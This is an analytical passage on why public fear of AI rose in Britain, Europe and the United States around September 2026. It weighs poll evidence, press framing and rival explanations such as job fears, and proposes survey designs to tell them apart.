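- **14 September:** Donald Trump calls the risk of extinction from AI a hoax.
- **Mid-September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower race. Sam Altman and Elon Musk support him.
- **Week of 14 September:** Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, takes up the theme in her annual speech to the European Parliament. If the people developing the technology are clear about this, she says, Europe should be too.
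- **21 September:** Members of the campaign group PauseAI protest outside the European Parliament in Brussels.

LBC reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, said early in the month that the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade was more than 10%. So the staff warnings were already in the news when Public First began its interviews. Von der Leyen spoke as the interviews were ending or afterwards, so her speech can explain little or none of the fear in that poll.

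European outlets soon reported the poll, but presented it in different ways. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki wrote of a panic that had started in Silicon Valley and spread through the West, and described the awkward position of EU leaders, who had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI. Hungary's Magyar Nemzet put Europe's lag and a "regulatory trap" in a subheading. Clubic reported that the French company Mistral had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent security incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. LBC emphasised people who were giving up AI, and quoted King Charles on its "existential dangers".

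These articles define the problem, in Entman's sense, as the end of humanity, a weak European industry or American companies that want to keep out rivals. Finding out which version was most common would require a content analysis of the whole month, but even a few articles show that the press reports polls as news. The Politico poll didn't cover Greece or Hungary, so readers there learned that people elsewhere were afraid, which might make those readers more worried too.

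None of the September polls compared Europeans' answers to the same question just before and just after the warnings. The closest in time is a one-question British poll by YouGov (2026), dated 10 September, on whether AI could realistically wipe out humanity. It could serve as a baseline for the effect of Amodei's call, but not of the first warnings, because Coxon had already resigned and the July letter was weeks old.

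YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the same week as several of the warnings, reports that worry had grown, but not necessarily in September. The ONS measure rose by 13 points in 22 months, or about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, a question asked in September 2025 and again in September 2026 would show a rise of about 7 points even without any warnings from Anthropic.

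Fear of catastrophe was already widespread before the Politico poll. YouGov found in December 2025 that most Britons were concerned about a threat to humanity, and GZERO Media lists loss of human control among the most common fears in Public First's earlier 15-country survey. Fear may have surged further by the time of the Politico poll, but the poll can't show by how much.

Opinium's poll, in which almost one in four Britons blamed the warnings for their using AI less or not at all, has a similar problem. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had already reported in July that 42% of people in the UK were deliberately limiting their use, mostly over privacy and security. Some of Opinium's respondents had probably begun to cut down before September and cited the warnings because they were in the news. The share was higher among 18- to 34-year-olds, at about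 a third, but this may also reflect how much they used AI to begin with, since only people who use AI can cut down. Later in the autumn, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons still used AI every week.

### Rival explanations

Coverage, statements by leaders, personal use of AI and fear of job loss could all have changed opinion. They should affect different people at different times:

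| Explanation | Who should change most | When |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | People who follow the news closely, whether or not they use AI | Soon after heavy coverage, perhaps fading later |
| Statements by leaders | Supporters of the leader, while opponents may move the other way | After the statement |
| Personal use | People who have recently started or stopped using AI | Gradually, whatever is in the news |
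| Fear of job loss | Workers in exposed jobs, and people looking for work | When hiring slows or employers cut jobs |

Fear of job loss best fits the timing of the rise in British concern. In the ONS survey, the share of adults who called employment an important issue facing the country grew from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026, while opinion of AI worsened. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in eight employers had made redundancies in the previous year, and suggests that AI is adding to fears about a weak job market. But the weak market alone could have made people anxious about work, and they might then have blamed AI because it was in the news.

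Fear for one's own job can't be the main reason why people of all ages have a poor opinion of AI, though pensioners may fear for their grandchildren's jobs. Nearly half of adults under 50 told the ONS that AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over, yet the share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ between age groups. When the ONS asked people how AI could harm their lives, they most often said that it makes false news hard to recognise (81%) and that companies could use their data without consent (77%).

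The same figures make personal use look less important than comparisons of users with non-users do. Two-thirds of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 20% of those under 30. If use reassured people, the young should have been less worried. The two influences may cancel out, if young people are reassured by using AI but worried about their jobs, while older people have neither the reassurance nor the job worries. Comparing retired users with retired non-users would remove most of the job effect, but people who already like AI may still be more likely to use it.

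The best sign that political leaders affect public concern comes from the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Coverage that affected everyone equally would have moved both groups. Conservatives may have followed politicians who play down the risk, or the two groups may have read different news. The gap could have opened at any time in those three years, and Trump's "hoax" remark came too late to explain much of it.

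Europe offers a similar test. If von der Leyen's speech influenced people, those who like the EU should have become more worried afterwards, while those who dislike it should have changed little or become less worried. If coverage in general influenced them, both groups' views should have changed. To Pontiki reported that caution about AI crossed party lines in Europe more than in the United States, which is slightly more consistent with an effect of general coverage. But that finding describes opinion at the time of the speech, so it can't show whether opinion changed afterwards.

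Daily surveys could separate a sudden jump from a trend that was already under way. For a survey that interviews a new random sample every day, researchers would estimate

share worried on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD*

where *D* is 0 before the warnings and 1 afterwards. The trend is *b*, and *c* is the extra worry that appeared when the warnings did. A large *c* would make job fears and personal use unlikely explanations, since neither changes much overnight. It would not separate the news from the people quoted in it. Researchers could do that by comparing people who saw the coverage with people who, for example, were on holiday and missed it.

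The Politico data already allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after Trump's remark. About 2,000 people per country answered over three days, and he made the remark on the second. Splitting the answers by day would leave about 700 people in each group, enough to detect a change of 5 or 6 points within a country, as long as people who answer on the first day are similar to those who answer on the third.

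Several British surveys were carried out in the months before September and could be repeated with the same questions. DSIT (2026), the government's technology department, ran the first round of a new survey from November 2025 to March 2026, which could be a baseline for later rounds. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) is the first report from a tracker survey of the public, young people, university students and employers, carried out in the second half of April. Because it surveys these groups separately, it is especially useful for testing the job explanation. If worry has grown since April among students about to look for work but not among employers, job fears are the more likely cause. If it has grown equally in every group, including people whose jobs are safe, news coverage is a better candidate.
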